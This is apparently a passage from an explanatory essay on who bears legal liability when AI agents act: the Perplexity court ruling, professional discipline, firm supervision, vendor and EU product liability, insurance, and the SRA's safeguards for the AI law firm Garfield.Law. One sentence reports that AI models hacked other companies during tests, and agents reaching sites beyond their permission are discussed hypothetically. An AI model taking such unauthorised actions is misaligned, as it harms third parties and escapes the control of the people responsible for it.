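According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court held that the law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that Perplexity's assistant, "however advanced", is a tool. Because the user's own browser had communicated with Amazon, the user had accessed the site and Perplexity had not. The court limited its decision to this design and lifted a preliminary injunction, but did not issue a final ruling on the case.

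This reasoning is less favourable to a professional than to Perplexity. If an agent running in a lawyer's browser opens a site it isn't allowed to access, the lawyer may be the one who accessed it. But the anti-hacking law also requires intent. Techdirt reports a general view that OpenAI and Anthropic probably didn't violate it when their models hacked other companies during tests, partly because no human decided to break in. Together, these two positions leave something close to Matthias's gap in criminal law, because the machine can't commit the offence and the person didn't intend to. The victim could still sue for negligence or breach of contract.

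As of early December 2026, no published discipline case against a lawyer, doctor or auditor appears to be based on an action that an AI agent took by itself. The California matters and the appeals court's suspensions all concern text that a person adopted. It is therefore untested whether a disciplinary tribunal would accept "I set it up carefully" as a defence, or how much care it would expect.

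### Firms, vendors and insurers

The firm is usually better placed than the individual to prevent an agent's mistakes, because it decides what the agent can open and send. The State Bar of California told managers in March 2026 that they must have reasonable policies, training and oversight for generative AI. In audit regulation, the FRC holds both firms and individuals accountable, Board Agenda reports.

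Courts apparently seldom punish managers for failing to supervise lawyers who misuse AI. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes one case in which a federal judge fined Lenden Webb $1,001, mainly for failing to supervise another lawyer at his firm who had filed fabricated citations. The judge probably chose that amount because California lawyers must report most court sanctions of $1,000 or more to the bar.

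Vendors control the model, and neither the firm nor the lawyer can change it. Making vendors pay would give them a reason to fix faults that affect hundreds of firms at once. But contracts often cap what a customer can recover, and Cohen acknowledged "some obstacles" to suing developers. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, though experts warn that American law may not cover rogue agents.

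The European Union has gone further with a revised product liability directive that treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for some harm from defects without proof of carelessness. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries but not purely financial losses, so it might help a patient in Europe whose AI-renewed blood thinner caused a bleed, but not someone who missed a deadline to sue.

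Insurance can compensate a victim without anyone deciding who deserves blame. An insurer could also charge less to a firm that restricts its agents' access and keeps good logs, which would reward care before an accident. But a policy normally pays only if the firm is legally liable, so it doesn't help someone harmed by an accident that was nobody's fault. Insurance also doesn't spare a lawyer from suspension, and most American states don't require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance.

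### Garfield AI

England requires law firms to have insurance. When its regulator authorised Garfield.Law, a firm built around AI, it relied on both this insurance and named, accountable individuals. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Philip Young, a co-founder and experienced litigator, told the Law Gazette that approval took eight months and that the regulator had given him "a grilling".

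The SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, lists the main safeguards in its announcement:

- The system takes a step only if the client has approved it.
- It can't propose case law, where the risk of invented authorities is high.
- The firm supervises and monitors the system, more closely in the launch phase.
- Named solicitors are responsible for all its outputs and "for anything that goes wrong".
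- The firm carries the minimum insurance that every regulated law firm needs.

The SRA states that Garfield "is not autonomous". The authorisation therefore still largely treats it as a tool, except that the client gives the approval instead of a lawyer. A builder chasing an unpaid invoice can confirm the amount and the date, but may not notice a legal mistake in the letter. The solicitors who monitor the system have to catch such mistakes.

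Young is in a much better position than Elish's pilots. He helped create the system he answers for, and he can change or stop it. A solicitor who joined later as the named person, with no say over the software, would be closer to a crumple zone, even though the announcement would read the same.

SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists Young in both compliance posts and dates the licence to 14 March 2025. The entry gives only the general conditions for licensed firms and doesn't mention AI, case law or client approval. The licence also permits far more than small debt claims, including probate work and speaking in court. The SRA may hold the firm to its safeguards through undertakings that the register doesn't show. Without such undertakings, if Garfield began sending letters without asking its clients, the SRA would have to rely on the general rules that apply to every firm.
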